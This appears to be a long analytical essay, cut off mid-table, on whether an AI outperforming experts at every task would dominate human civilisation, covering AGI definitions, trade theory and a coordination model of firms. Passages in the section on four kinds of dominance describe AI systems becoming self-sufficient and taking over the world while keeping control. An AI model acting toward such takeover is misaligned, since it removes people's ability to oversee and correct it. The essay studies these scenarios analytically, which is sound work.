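# Does outperforming experts at every task mean dominating the human enterprise?

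## What "better at every task" and "dominating the human enterprise" mean

Some argue that an AI system that outperformed the best human experts at every scientific, engineering and mathematical task would be superior to human civilisation as a whole. They reason that if no person could beat the system at any single task, people working together could not beat it at all the tasks combined.

The inference starts from task superiority, which means doing better than the best human experts on every task in a stated list, taken one at a time. It ends in dominance over the human enterprise, that is, over everything people do together: production, research, government, care, culture and the institutions that join them. "Better at every task" depends on which tasks are in the list and on whom the system has to beat, and "dominance" can mean at least four things that need not arrive together. (A different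 argument, that such a system would redesign itself and pull ever further ahead in an "intelligence explosion", reaches a similar conclusion by another road.)

### Tasks, jobs and roles

A task is a bounded piece of work whose result one can judge regardless of who did it, such as proving a lemma or sizing a beam for a bridge. A job is a bundle of tasks, and employers can bundle them in more than one way. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) traces the boundaries of jobs to a trade-off. Dividing work more finely brings gains from specialisation, but fitting the pieces back together takes extra work.

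*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist whose job has five steps (most economists would call them tasks): defining the business question, fetching the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. In the paper's model, a firm can hand the three middle steps to an AI system as one request and have the data scientist check only the final report. Checking takes the same effort whether the AI did one step or three. The firm can therefore benefit from giving the AI a step that, on its own, would be better given to a person, because the AI is already doing the neighbouring steps. So even within one job, knowing who is best at each step is not enough to determine who does it, although in this example the difference favours the AI.

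A role is a position, such as judge, parent or owner, whose holder has rights and duties that others recognise. A judge's tasks include summarising evidence and drafting judgments. An AI system could do all of a judge's tasks better than the judge, but its draft judgments would still not bind anyone. Showing that an AI system would also hold the role therefore requires a further argument.

Trade theory distinguishes absolute from comparative advantage. A party has an absolute advantage in something if it produces more of it than another party from the same input, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other things to produce it. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary has the absolute advantage in both surgery and typing, but each hour she types is an hour she can't spend on surgery, so the secretary has the comparative advantage in typing. Task superiority resembles absolute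 advantage in everything, except that a better result may take far more input. No party can have a comparative advantage in everything, which is why the textbook proof of gains from trade holds even when one partner is better at producing everything. Price matters as well as quality. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sets out a framework in which firms compare the unit cost of labour and of capital for each task and choose the cheaper. A system could therefore produce better results at every task and still not be used because it costs more.

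### Whom the system has to beat

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to checklist definitions of intelligence because the space of possible skills is effectively unbounded, so nobody can test them one by one. Adding learning itself to the checklist partly answers this objection. The inference at issue here names science, engineering and mathematics, a broad range but far from every task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a five-level scale of generality, due to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose top level is the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. That would also include law, persuasion and management. Most definitions cover only cognitive tasks, but a good deal of science is physical work at a lab bench.

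The choice of which humans to compare the system with matters even more. The lowest standard is an ordinary person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A system could meet either standard and still perform worse than specialists in every field.

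A higher standard is to outperform the best expert on each task. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades systems by percentile among adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent and literate in it. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" at least the 90th and "Exceptional" at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans, and one that does so across a wide range of tasks is, in this scheme, artificial superintelligence (ASI). Outperforming 100% of chemists at a task means beating each of them individually, which is different from beating all of them together.

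The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), has a similar pair of milestones. The first, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts learning new skills among those tasks. The second, ASI, requires a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional, which is a very large margin but is still measured against individuals.

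Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* adds time limits and group sizes to the comparison. He defines a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t for the task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at answering questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI at diagnosing patients or sitting exams, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects and making new scientific discoveries. He compares systems with experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that "better than most humans at chess" hardly means anything. A (t,n)-AGI extends the definition to groups, outperforming any n people working together for time t. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform everyone alive working together on a problem for a year.

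Ngo's time scale more or less ends at a year, because he thinks that longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, can almost always be broken into subtasks that don't require the full context. A commenter replied that people take more than a year to gain expertise in a field, and that a system unable to learn new professions would leave people with work to do. The inference from outperforming experts at every task to dominating the human enterprise also depends on the assumption that large projects can be divided into smaller tasks without much loss.

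Genewein and colleagues also compare ASI with groups. They describe it as similar to the top level of Morris and colleagues, but with large groups of experts in place of individuals. As an illustration, they say an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for 10 years with the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. It would also finish sooner, by a factor of perhaps 10 or more. They specify 2010 because people with unlimited time and modern tools could always match an ASI by first building one and then asking it. Tens of thousands of experts working for 10 years is between a hundred thousand and a million person-years, about the effort of a whole research field. Ngo's group would have at least 8,000 times as much labour but only a tenth of the calendar time, and it isn't obvious which group would be harder to beat.

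For a given task, h₁ is the best result that any single expert can achieve, hₙ is the best that a well-coordinated group of up to n people can achieve, and a is the AI system's result. Since the group can always defer to its best member, hₙ is never below h₁. Task superiority means that a > h₁ on every task, whereas beating the collective means that a > hₙ. The first does not imply the second, because a may lie between h₁ and hₙ. The gap between h₁ and hₙ is what organisation adds, and it ranges from roughly nil for mental arithmetic to nearly all of hₙ for designing an airliner.

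Genewein and colleagues consider a still more demanding definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They set it aside partly because it raises the bar, possibly by a lot if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities far into the ASI range. It also invites what they call a common oversight, which is to forget that people would still be needed to use a powerful ASI for outputs that people find useful and worthwhile. People would therefore be far from obsolete even if they could add no cognitive work to the ASI.

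Under the definitions used by Genewein and colleagues and by Ngo, a system counts as superintelligent only if it outperforms expert collectives or all eight billion humans. A superintelligent system therefore outperforms organised humanity by definition, but this doesn't establish whether a system that outperforms each expert individually would also outperform them working together. That question arises only for definitions that compare the system with individuals, task by task.

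Some definitions equate the two. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, defines "full" AGI task by task, as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top expert level. The chapter then equates this with the combined intelligence of large collections of top experts, and compares it to the ten most competent people the reader knows wrapped into one. But having ten people's skills in one head is not the same as having ten people's labour, let alone that of an organisation of ten thousand. The equation may be correct, but it is the inference in dispute, and the chapter makes it part of a definition.

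The plural "humans" can hide the same shift in meaning. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes Nick Bostrom's description of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This could mean the performance of any individual human or of humans together. OpenAI's charter has the same ambiguity when it describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A reader who accepts the individual reading at the start of an argument and the collective one at the end has assumed the conclusion without noticing.

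Helen Toner, writing in 2026, explains why such differences used to seem harmless. People who expected AI to improve smoothly from one level to the next could expect it to meet all the definitions at about the same time. Actual progress has been so uneven that some serious people claim AGI has already arrived while others put it a decade or more away. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She had sat on a panel whose members expected that within five years AI could do everything the best human experts can do, and that over the following ten it would create more jobs than it destroyed. When she pressed some of them on the tension, they backed off and asked what AGI really means. Perhaps they didn't need to give up the definition, since the two beliefs may well be compatible.

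### Four kinds of dominance

Being better at every task means having the ability to outperform experts. Morris and colleagues argue that showing the ability should be enough to earn a label such as AGI, even if nobody deploys the system, because legal, social and ethical hurdles may prevent deployment. Dominance depends on what actually happens in the world, so a system kept in a locked laboratory could outperform every living expert without dominating anything.

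One form of dominance is producing more than humanity does, which depends on quantity as well as skill. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats AGI as a recipe for turning computing power into any kind of useful work. On the rough estimates he cites, a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all those computers. If a machine needed as much computing as a brain to do the same work, even AGI that could do any kind of useful work would not yet outproduce humanity. I would not rely on the exact ratio, because the estimate for computers dates from 2023, the stock has grown fast since, and machines may need much less computing than brains do.

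Another form is making human work add nothing, so that people can no longer improve on what the AI does alone. This does not follow from being outproduced. In the simplest version of Restrepo's model, once computers can do all the work, total output is

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the stock of computing power, H is human labour measured by the computing it would take to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of computing. As Q grows without limit, labour's share of income, H/(Q + H), shrinks towards zero. Labour's contribution, A × H, does not shrink at all, because each hour that a person works frees some computing for another use. People in that economy produce a vanishing fraction of the total and still earn positive wages.

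The reverse can happen too, if obsolescence means that people cannot improve the system's answer to any problem it takes on. Imagine one such machine, too expensive to copy. No team of engineers could help it, yet it would handle a tiny part of the world's work and humanity would go on producing nearly everything else. It would also depend on the crew at the power station, and its owner could switch it off. (On a stricter reading, where human work adds nothing to anything anywhere, the system would have to outproduce people and do without them as well.)

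A third form of dominance is being able to carry on without people. Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The machines would have to repair the grid, mine quartz, etch wafers and build data centres, and eventually discover new science as old resources ran out. AI systems that could in principle run this whole chain might still fail to be self-sufficient, because if people were building and maintaining the power plants until they died, there might not be enough robots to take over. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with Asterisk, Cotra also suggests weaker milestones, based for example on how many people it takes to sustain a given number of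 AIs.

Self-sufficiency doesn't imply any of the other forms. A remote farming village may feed and clothe itself for centuries without outproducing the country around it or governing anyone beyond its fields, and still benefit from a visiting doctor. A small colony of self-repairing machines could be in the same position. Conversely, a network of data centres could outproduce humanity and still stop running within weeks if its human technicians stopped coming to work.

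The last form is control over what happens. Small groups have often ruled populations that produced far more than they did and whose labour they depended on, so a group can have control without producing more or being self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Conversely, people might own the computers in Restrepo's economy and decide how they are used, even if human labour adds little to total output.

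It also matters whether the AI or the people using it have control. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine" on which the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming strategic superiority over everyone else. That actor could be a company or a state that uses the AI to rule, without the AI itself controlling anything.

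## The case that superiority at every task carries over to the whole

### From one machine to a country of geniuses

The statistician I. J. Good made an early version of the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

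Good's argument begins by moving from all intellectual activities to machine design, which is one of them. But his definition compares the machine with one person at a time, and designing a leading processor takes thousands of engineers at many firms. A machine could surpass each of them at their own part of the work and still fall short of what they achieve together. Good's first step therefore relies on an unstated assumption that what holds for individuals also holds for a group.

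Good did consider the cost. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought that one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the £100,000 million at which another author had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes. He was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant.

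Bostrom's (2009) short essay *Superintelligence*, which preceded his book of the same name, defines a superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. Bostrom too thought that people would have no need to invent anything after it, because by definition it would be a far better inventor "than we are". The argument again moves, without saying so, from the best brains in the definition to "we" in the conclusion. Bostrom does offer some support for this step, arguing that human brain power is the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, adding a great deal of better brain power should speed up the development of civilisation as a whole.

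Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also describes a collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller intellects. According to Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 5*, adding intellects or organising them better improves it, and it does best at work that can be divided into parts and done in parallel. An organisation can qualify if its collective intelligence is high enough, according to a passage in Pollock's notes on the book. This makes the argument's comparison fairer, since many copies of a machine then compete with many people.

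Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use a computer in every way that a remote worker can, and it can work alone for days or weeks. The resources used to train it can also run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can collaborate as people do. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

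*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 sequel, asks the reader to imagine 50 million such geniuses who take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. That amounts to the thinking time of 500 million people, or about a seventh of the world's workforce, before allowing for quality or the fact that software doesn't sleep. Unlike Good's definition, Amodei's covers the number of machines and their ability to cooperate. His version is therefore much stronger, but it also assumes much more at the start.

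### The argument in premises

Bostrom's book often leaves its conclusions implicit, a complaint that *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes before rebuilding his main argument from premises. The argument from tasks to the whole needs similar treatment. Suppose that a copy of the system outperforms the best expert at every task. Five further premises lead from there to a conclusion about output:

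1. Better performance at each task raises the total output of the human enterprise.
2. The list of tasks is complete, so total output depends on no task outside it.
3. The value of a task's result does not depend on who produced it.
4. The system can run in enough copies, at low enough cost, to do at least as much work on every task as people do.
5. The copies can work together at least as well as people do.

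Therefore, the copies together can produce more than humanity does.

To see why this follows, let x₁, …, xₖ be the amounts of work that humanity completes on each of the k tasks, adjusted for quality. Total output is

Y = F(x₁, …, xₖ),

and premise 2 means that F has no other inputs. Now imagine that copies take over every job in the world and keep the human organisation chart. Premise 4 supplies enough of them. Each copy does its tasks better than the person it replaces and, by premise 5, cooperates with its colleagues at least as well. The copies therefore complete some larger amount zᵢ > xᵢ on every task. By premise 3, the same function F applies to their work, and by premise 1, F rises with each of its inputs. So F(z₁, …, zₖ) > F(x₁, …, xₖ).

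This derivation compares many copies with many people, so it doesn't depend on one copy outperforming an organisation. It assumes that the copies can organise themselves at least as well as people do, and they may be able to do better.

Critics usually object that the inference commits the fallacy of composition, which is to assume that a whole must have the properties of its parts. Eleven footballers who are each the best in the world in their position can lose to a team that has trained together for years. But some properties carry over. If every brick in one wall is heavier than the matching brick in another, the first wall is heavier, because a wall's weight is the sum of its bricks' weights. Whether a property carries over depends on how the whole is related to its parts, and the full argument's premises specify that relation for the human enterprise. The objection therefore succeeds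 against someone who argues directly from "better at every task" to "better overall", but a critic of the full argument has to show that a particular premise is false.

The conclusion no longer follows if any of the five premises is missing. Without premise 1, better work might leave the total where it was. If the lawyers on both sides of every lawsuit became twice as good, the courts would still declare the same number of winners. (The derivation needs only a weaker version of this premise, that output rises when all the tasks improve together.) Without premise 2, the copies might design a thousand power stations with nobody to pour the concrete, and one missing task can hold down the total however well they do the rest. Without premise 3, the copies might draft excellent court judgments that had no legal force. Without premise 4, there might be only one brilliant machine because nobody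 could afford to run a second. Without premise 5, 50 million geniuses might duplicate and contradict each other's work.

Even with all five premises, the conclusion only covers what the copies could produce if somebody put them to work. It leaves open whether human work would add anything, whether the copies could carry on without people, and who would control them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that many economists' growth models show the economy growing by 20% a year or more once machines can do every task. Under some conditions the models even predict infinite output in finite time, which probably means they leave something out.

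### Copying, speed and shared memory

Premises 4 and 5 are more plausible for software than for people. No country could train 50 million scientists to the level of a Nobel Prize winner, and if one did, the scientists would have trouble agreeing.

It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a human expert, and the next one has to start from nothing. A developer trains a digital system once, and Bostrom points out that each new copy can start work with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated. Genewein and colleagues add that operators can copy a system's memory as well as its code, and can pause a copy and restart it later without loss. Operators could train one specialist in a rare disease, run ten thousand copies during an outbreak and shut them down afterwards. Copying also makes it easier to outperform experts at every task, because only one copy has to learn each skill.

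It is less clear whether the copies would be cheap enough. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. But they warn that more advanced systems may need far more computing, and that rivals such as cyber attackers and defenders may respond to lower prices by using more computing. The estimate is also for work that AI can already do, and a system that beats experts at everything might be much more expensive to run, at least at first.

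A collective superintelligence is limited by how far its work can be divided, but speed helps even with work that can't be divided among extra copies. If each step of a proof depends on the one before, a thousand mathematicians can't finish it a thousand times sooner by taking a step each, but a faster mathematician can finish it sooner. An artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, according to Bostrom, but whole systems have a much smaller advantage. Amodei estimates 10 to 100 times human speed, based on existing models, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20.

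People must put what they have learned into words to share it, and much is lost in the process. A digital system can store everything it takes in and produces, and other copies can replay the record. Copies of the same model can even average the numerical corrections each has made to its internal settings, so that all of them learn from what each has tried. However, Genewein and colleagues note that a recording of somebody else's decisions may not contain enough information to teach a system how to decide. Copies would probably also share mistakes as readily as skills. Even perfect sharing of knowledge would not settle who should do what, so shared memory is not enough to support premise 5.

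Digital systems have some disadvantages too. Brains may use less energy for the same work, since analogue computation could in principle be more efficient, and digital machines have to convert signals between analogue and digital whenever they interact with the physical world. But all the advantages of digital systems grow as computers improve, and better chips don't make human brains faster.

### Can a superior researcher build whatever is missing?

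Science, engineering and mathematics make up a long list of tasks, but nursing, policing, cooking and lobbying are not on it. As it stands, then, the claim that a system is superior at every scientific, engineering and mathematical task does not satisfy premise 2. Its defenders can replace the premise with another:

2*. For any task missing from the list, a system superior at research can develop something that does it, such as a robot, a program or a better way of organising people or machines.

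Bostrom's book contains a general version of this idea. In Grace's summary, different kinds of superintelligence have different "direct reach", because each is good at different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. Good's step to machine design is an early example. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop molecular manufacturing, medical nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes, among other technologies. Amodei uses the same idea to answer the objection that his geniuses have no bodies. He replies that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots.

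The idea has a good precedent. People can't fly or lift a shipping container, but they have built aircraft and cranes that can. A better engineer than any human should be able to fill more gaps of this kind. But turning a robot design into a robot workforce requires mining metals, building factories and installing machines, and until that is finished the system depends on people for whatever it can't yet do. The "eventually" in the claim about indirect reach could therefore mean a long delay. Premise 2* also doesn't solve the problem with premise 3, because if people care who produced a result, no invention can make it equally valuable from anyone.

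Amodei himself lists five factors that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them, so being cleverer might not help much.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely buys only about ten more days, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000.
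- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and the behaviour of governments slow things down, and a system that respects them has to wait.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation that erases information uses some energy.

Amodei replies that many of these limits loosen with time. A superior researcher might replace an experiment on live animals with one in a dish, help to build a bigger accelerator or improve the system of clinical trials. The limits would hold such a researcher back heavily at first, and the researcher would later find ways around more of them, though never all. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI, which he expects to have a smaller effect than people might imagine.

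Amodei considers biology, where about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, arguably accounts for more than half of the progress. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment a certain number of times, and each round takes time.

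His evidence for the factor of ten is suggestive but not strong. The same few people often make several of the big discoveries, which he takes as a sign that skill matters more than luck. But one famous discovery also makes it easier for a researcher to attract money and good students. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. The delay looks like a shortage of ideas only in hindsight, because nobody in the 1980s could tell which of the many odd features of bacteria would turn out to be useful.

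Ten times the discoveries would be a modest result for millions of geniuses working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but it would still be ten times what human biologists achieve. The limits Amodei describes therefore don't undermine the claim that the system would do more research than humanity. They do affect premise 2*, because they determine how long the system would take to supply a missing ability. Suppose human engineers would need 30 years to develop a robot that could do a nurse's physical work. If robotics sped up as much as Amodei expects biology to, the system would need three years to design the robot, and then someone would have to manufacture millions of them.

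Human institutions are the hardest case for Amodei's reply. A system might design a much better clinical trial, but regulators would have to accept it. He points out that approval can be fast when a treatment works really well, as with the mRNA Covid vaccines, which took nine months, though he thinks two would have been enough. He also says nuclear power and supersonic flight worked but had much less impact than they could have had, because of regulation or misplaced fears, and more research would not obviously have changed that.

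Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the automation start-up Mechanize, made a related point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said calling the arrival of advanced AI an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and the movement of people into cities. A defender of premise 2* can answer that a superior system could help to invent new forms of law and finance too. This is fair, although those inventions have an effect only once a great many people adopt them.

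### Is research where most of the value lies?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett question the importance of research more directly in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They agree that a technology that fully automated research and development but did nothing else would be highly valuable, probably adding at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they think using the same technology to do ordinary work would be worth much more.

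Erdil and Barnett base their argument on a breakdown of American growth. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year. On official estimates, research paid for by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett add about the same for public research, which has a smaller budget but larger benefits for everyone else. The total of 0.4 points is only about a fifth of the growth. Around half came from capital deepening (more or better equipment per worker), and much of the rest came from improvements such as better management and learning on the job.

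They make a similar comparison for the future. In the United States, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, which they put at around five times the effect of 1% more research. Even if research inputs explained all the productivity growth that labour and capital don't account for, 1% more research would have only half the effect of 1% more labour. Firms and governments also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. If AI can replace any kind of labour, the biggest gains should come from the kind the economy spends most on.

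These figures count against the view that a system confined to research would outproduce humanity, but they count less against premise 2*. When a factory buys a better machine tool, the accounts record much of the gain under capital, even if the tool would not exist without earlier research. Robots invented by AI would probably also be recorded largely as capital. Research's small share of past growth is therefore weak evidence on whether research could supply a missing ability. It does show that most of the gain comes when people build and use what researchers invent, which usually takes much longer than inventing it.

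Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could improve very far by automating AI research alone. New ideas need experiments, which need computing power, and ideas and experiments may be poor substitutes for each other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when the swap is hard. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. In a standard model with equal weights on ideas and experiments, an elasticity of 0.7 would mean that unlimited ideas could raise output only about fivefold if the number of experiments stayed fixed. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and that an elasticity of 1 or more would remove this ceiling.

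They also point out that decades of better programming tools and laboratory equipment have not caused an explosion in research. This evidence is somewhat dated, because they wrote when GPT-4.5 was current. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI, and that this was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next systems. He runs the company and has an obvious interest in the claim, but it suggests that earlier tools are a poor guide to AI's effect on research.

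A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, gives reasons to expect AI companies to automate their own research early. AI researchers are expensive, their work is lightly regulated, and the companies have plenty of data on how researchers work. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because a field can advance despite many bad ideas if it gets a few very good ones. The reply adds that research on chips, cyber operations and weapons could increase a country's power more than broad automation would, even if it contributed less to growth. That may be true, but it concerns control, and the five premises lead only to a conclusion about output.

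For the argument from tasks, the most useful part of Erdil and Barnett's case may be a list of what medical scientists do. They took 14 tasks from an American survey of occupations and judged that only six, such as writing articles and grant applications, needed abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures fell into that group. The other four involved work such as handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They argue that AI will be able to do most ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work.

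This creates a problem for claims about "every scientific task". If the phrase covers only the reasoning, a system could satisfy it without being able to run a laboratory, and the argument would have to rely on premise 2* for the rest. If it covers everything scientists do, the system must also be able to handle physical objects, operate equipment and work with other people. Those abilities would carry over to many other jobs, so the argument would rely on premise 2* much less.

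Erdil and Barnett expect AI to eventually outperform people at nearly all economically valuable activities. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of them says that AI systems will in the long run match or exceed human performance, "either collectively or individually", in virtually all domains. They disagree with Amodei largely about how this will happen. He describes geniuses in a datacentre whose discoveries change the world, while they expect AI to take over much of the ordinary work before it can do all of the research.

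## Why organisations can outperform more capable individuals

Organisations do most research and nearly all production. Critics therefore object that outperforming individual experts at every task doesn't show that an AI system would outperform an organisation, whose output also depends on how its members divide the work and combine the results.

The five-premise argument's only answer to this objection is premise 5, which assumes that the copies work together at least as well as people do. Outperforming experts on a list of scientific, engineering and mathematical tasks doesn't guarantee this, because the list might not include running a department.

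### What dividing the work gains and costs

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men made about 48,000 pins a day by dividing the eighteen or so operations among themselves. He doubted that an untrained man working alone could make 20 a day. Smith thought that people who stick to one operation get quicker at it, lose no time switching tasks, and think of machines that make the work easier. These reasons apply less strongly to copies of an AI system that already outperforms experts at every operation, because it hardly needs to practise any of them and can probably switch between them quickly. The copies would still gain from working at the same time.

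In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends on countless facts about particular times and places, such as which warehouse has spare room this week, and that no person or office has all of them. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. An AI system could be the best logistics planner and still lack the information about the warehouse. Its owners could put a copy in every warehouse, but the copies would then have to share their information, which again depends on premise 5.

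Dividing work also makes it harder to coordinate. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that specialisation is usually limited by the difficulty of coordinating specialists, and less often by the size of the market, which was Smith's explanation. Each extra specialist lets the others do narrower jobs but is also one more person to coordinate. A team should grow until the extra coordination would cancel out the output the next member adds. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) applies much the same test to groups of AI agents, whose gains from specialisation, diversity, parallel work and checking have to outweigh the effort of keeping each other informed.

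### Coders, writers and coordinators

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), all of Google DeepMind, build this trade-off into a model of firms that can employ people, AI copies or both. Their main example has fourteen people. Six are coders, with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers, with a skill of 1 at coding and 9 at writing. The other two are coordinators, who have a skill of only 1 at each task but are very good at helping others work together.

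A firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

L = 2/(1/s₁ + 1/s₂),

where s₁ is their average skill at coding and s₂ their average skill at writing. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a firm that writes badly gains little from coding brilliantly. A coder working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks and has a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence", because the team combines skills that none of its members has alone.

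Output per worker in a firm of m workers is

F/m = L × exp(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)ᶜ × 1/(1 + m),

where φ is 7/4 and c is the workers' average coordination, 0.75 for a coder or writer and 0.97 for a coordinator. The exponential term is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The term (1 + m)ᶜ is what workers gain by building on each other's output, and 1/(1 + m) is what they lose by spreading their attention over more colleagues.

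To find the size at which output per worker peaks, take logarithms and set the derivative with respect to m to zero. This gives φ/(1 + m)² = (1 − c)/(1 + m), so the best size is

m* = φ/(1 − c) − 1.

Competence multiplies output per worker by the same factor at every firm size, so better coders make a firm more productive without changing how many people it should employ. Coordination changes that number a great deal. The best size is 6 when c is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. If c is above 1, there is no best size, because a bigger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues concede that this formula is a little ad hoc, and their general model relies on broader assumptions.

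Before any AI arrives, a coder produces 3.6 units alone and 5.0 in a firm of six coders. If the twelve specialists form two firms, each with three coders and three writers, they produce 13.8 units per person. Merging the two firms would reduce their total output from 165 to 159 units, because the extra coordination would use up more output than the finer division of labour would add. A coder's pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13 when she starts working with writers, although she codes no better than before.

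Adding a coordinator who can barely code or write to each firm lowers the firm's competence from 5 to about 4.4, but raises the two firms' total output from 165 to 182. Each coordinator earns 2.41, more than three times what she could make alone, yet a test of individual skills would rank the two coordinators last of the fourteen people.

### Four kinds of AI in the same economy

Imas and colleagues then let firms run as many copies of an AI as they like, at a cost of 1 per copy. A person can always stay out of production and get 0.25, her "outside option". Firms sell in a large market, with enough demand at a price of 0.3 for everything people can produce, and in a niche market, with demand for only 200 units. The table gives the results for four kinds of AI, which differ in their skill at both tasks and in how well they coordinate.

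| | AI skill | AI coordination | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | all 12 work, for 4.15 | both work, for 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | all 12 work, for 2.90 | both work, for 1.30 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | all 12 work, for 0.39 | both work, for 0.48 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | all 12 work, for 0.41 | about one works, for 0.25 |
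| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | all 12 work, for 0.27 | neither works |

In this example, "minimal AGI" matches the average person's competence and coordination, and a mixed human team is still about three times as competent as the AI. But firms can copy the AI, and the extra output lowers the price in the large market from 0.30 to about 0.20. The specialists' pay also falls by roughly a third, although nobody loses a job.

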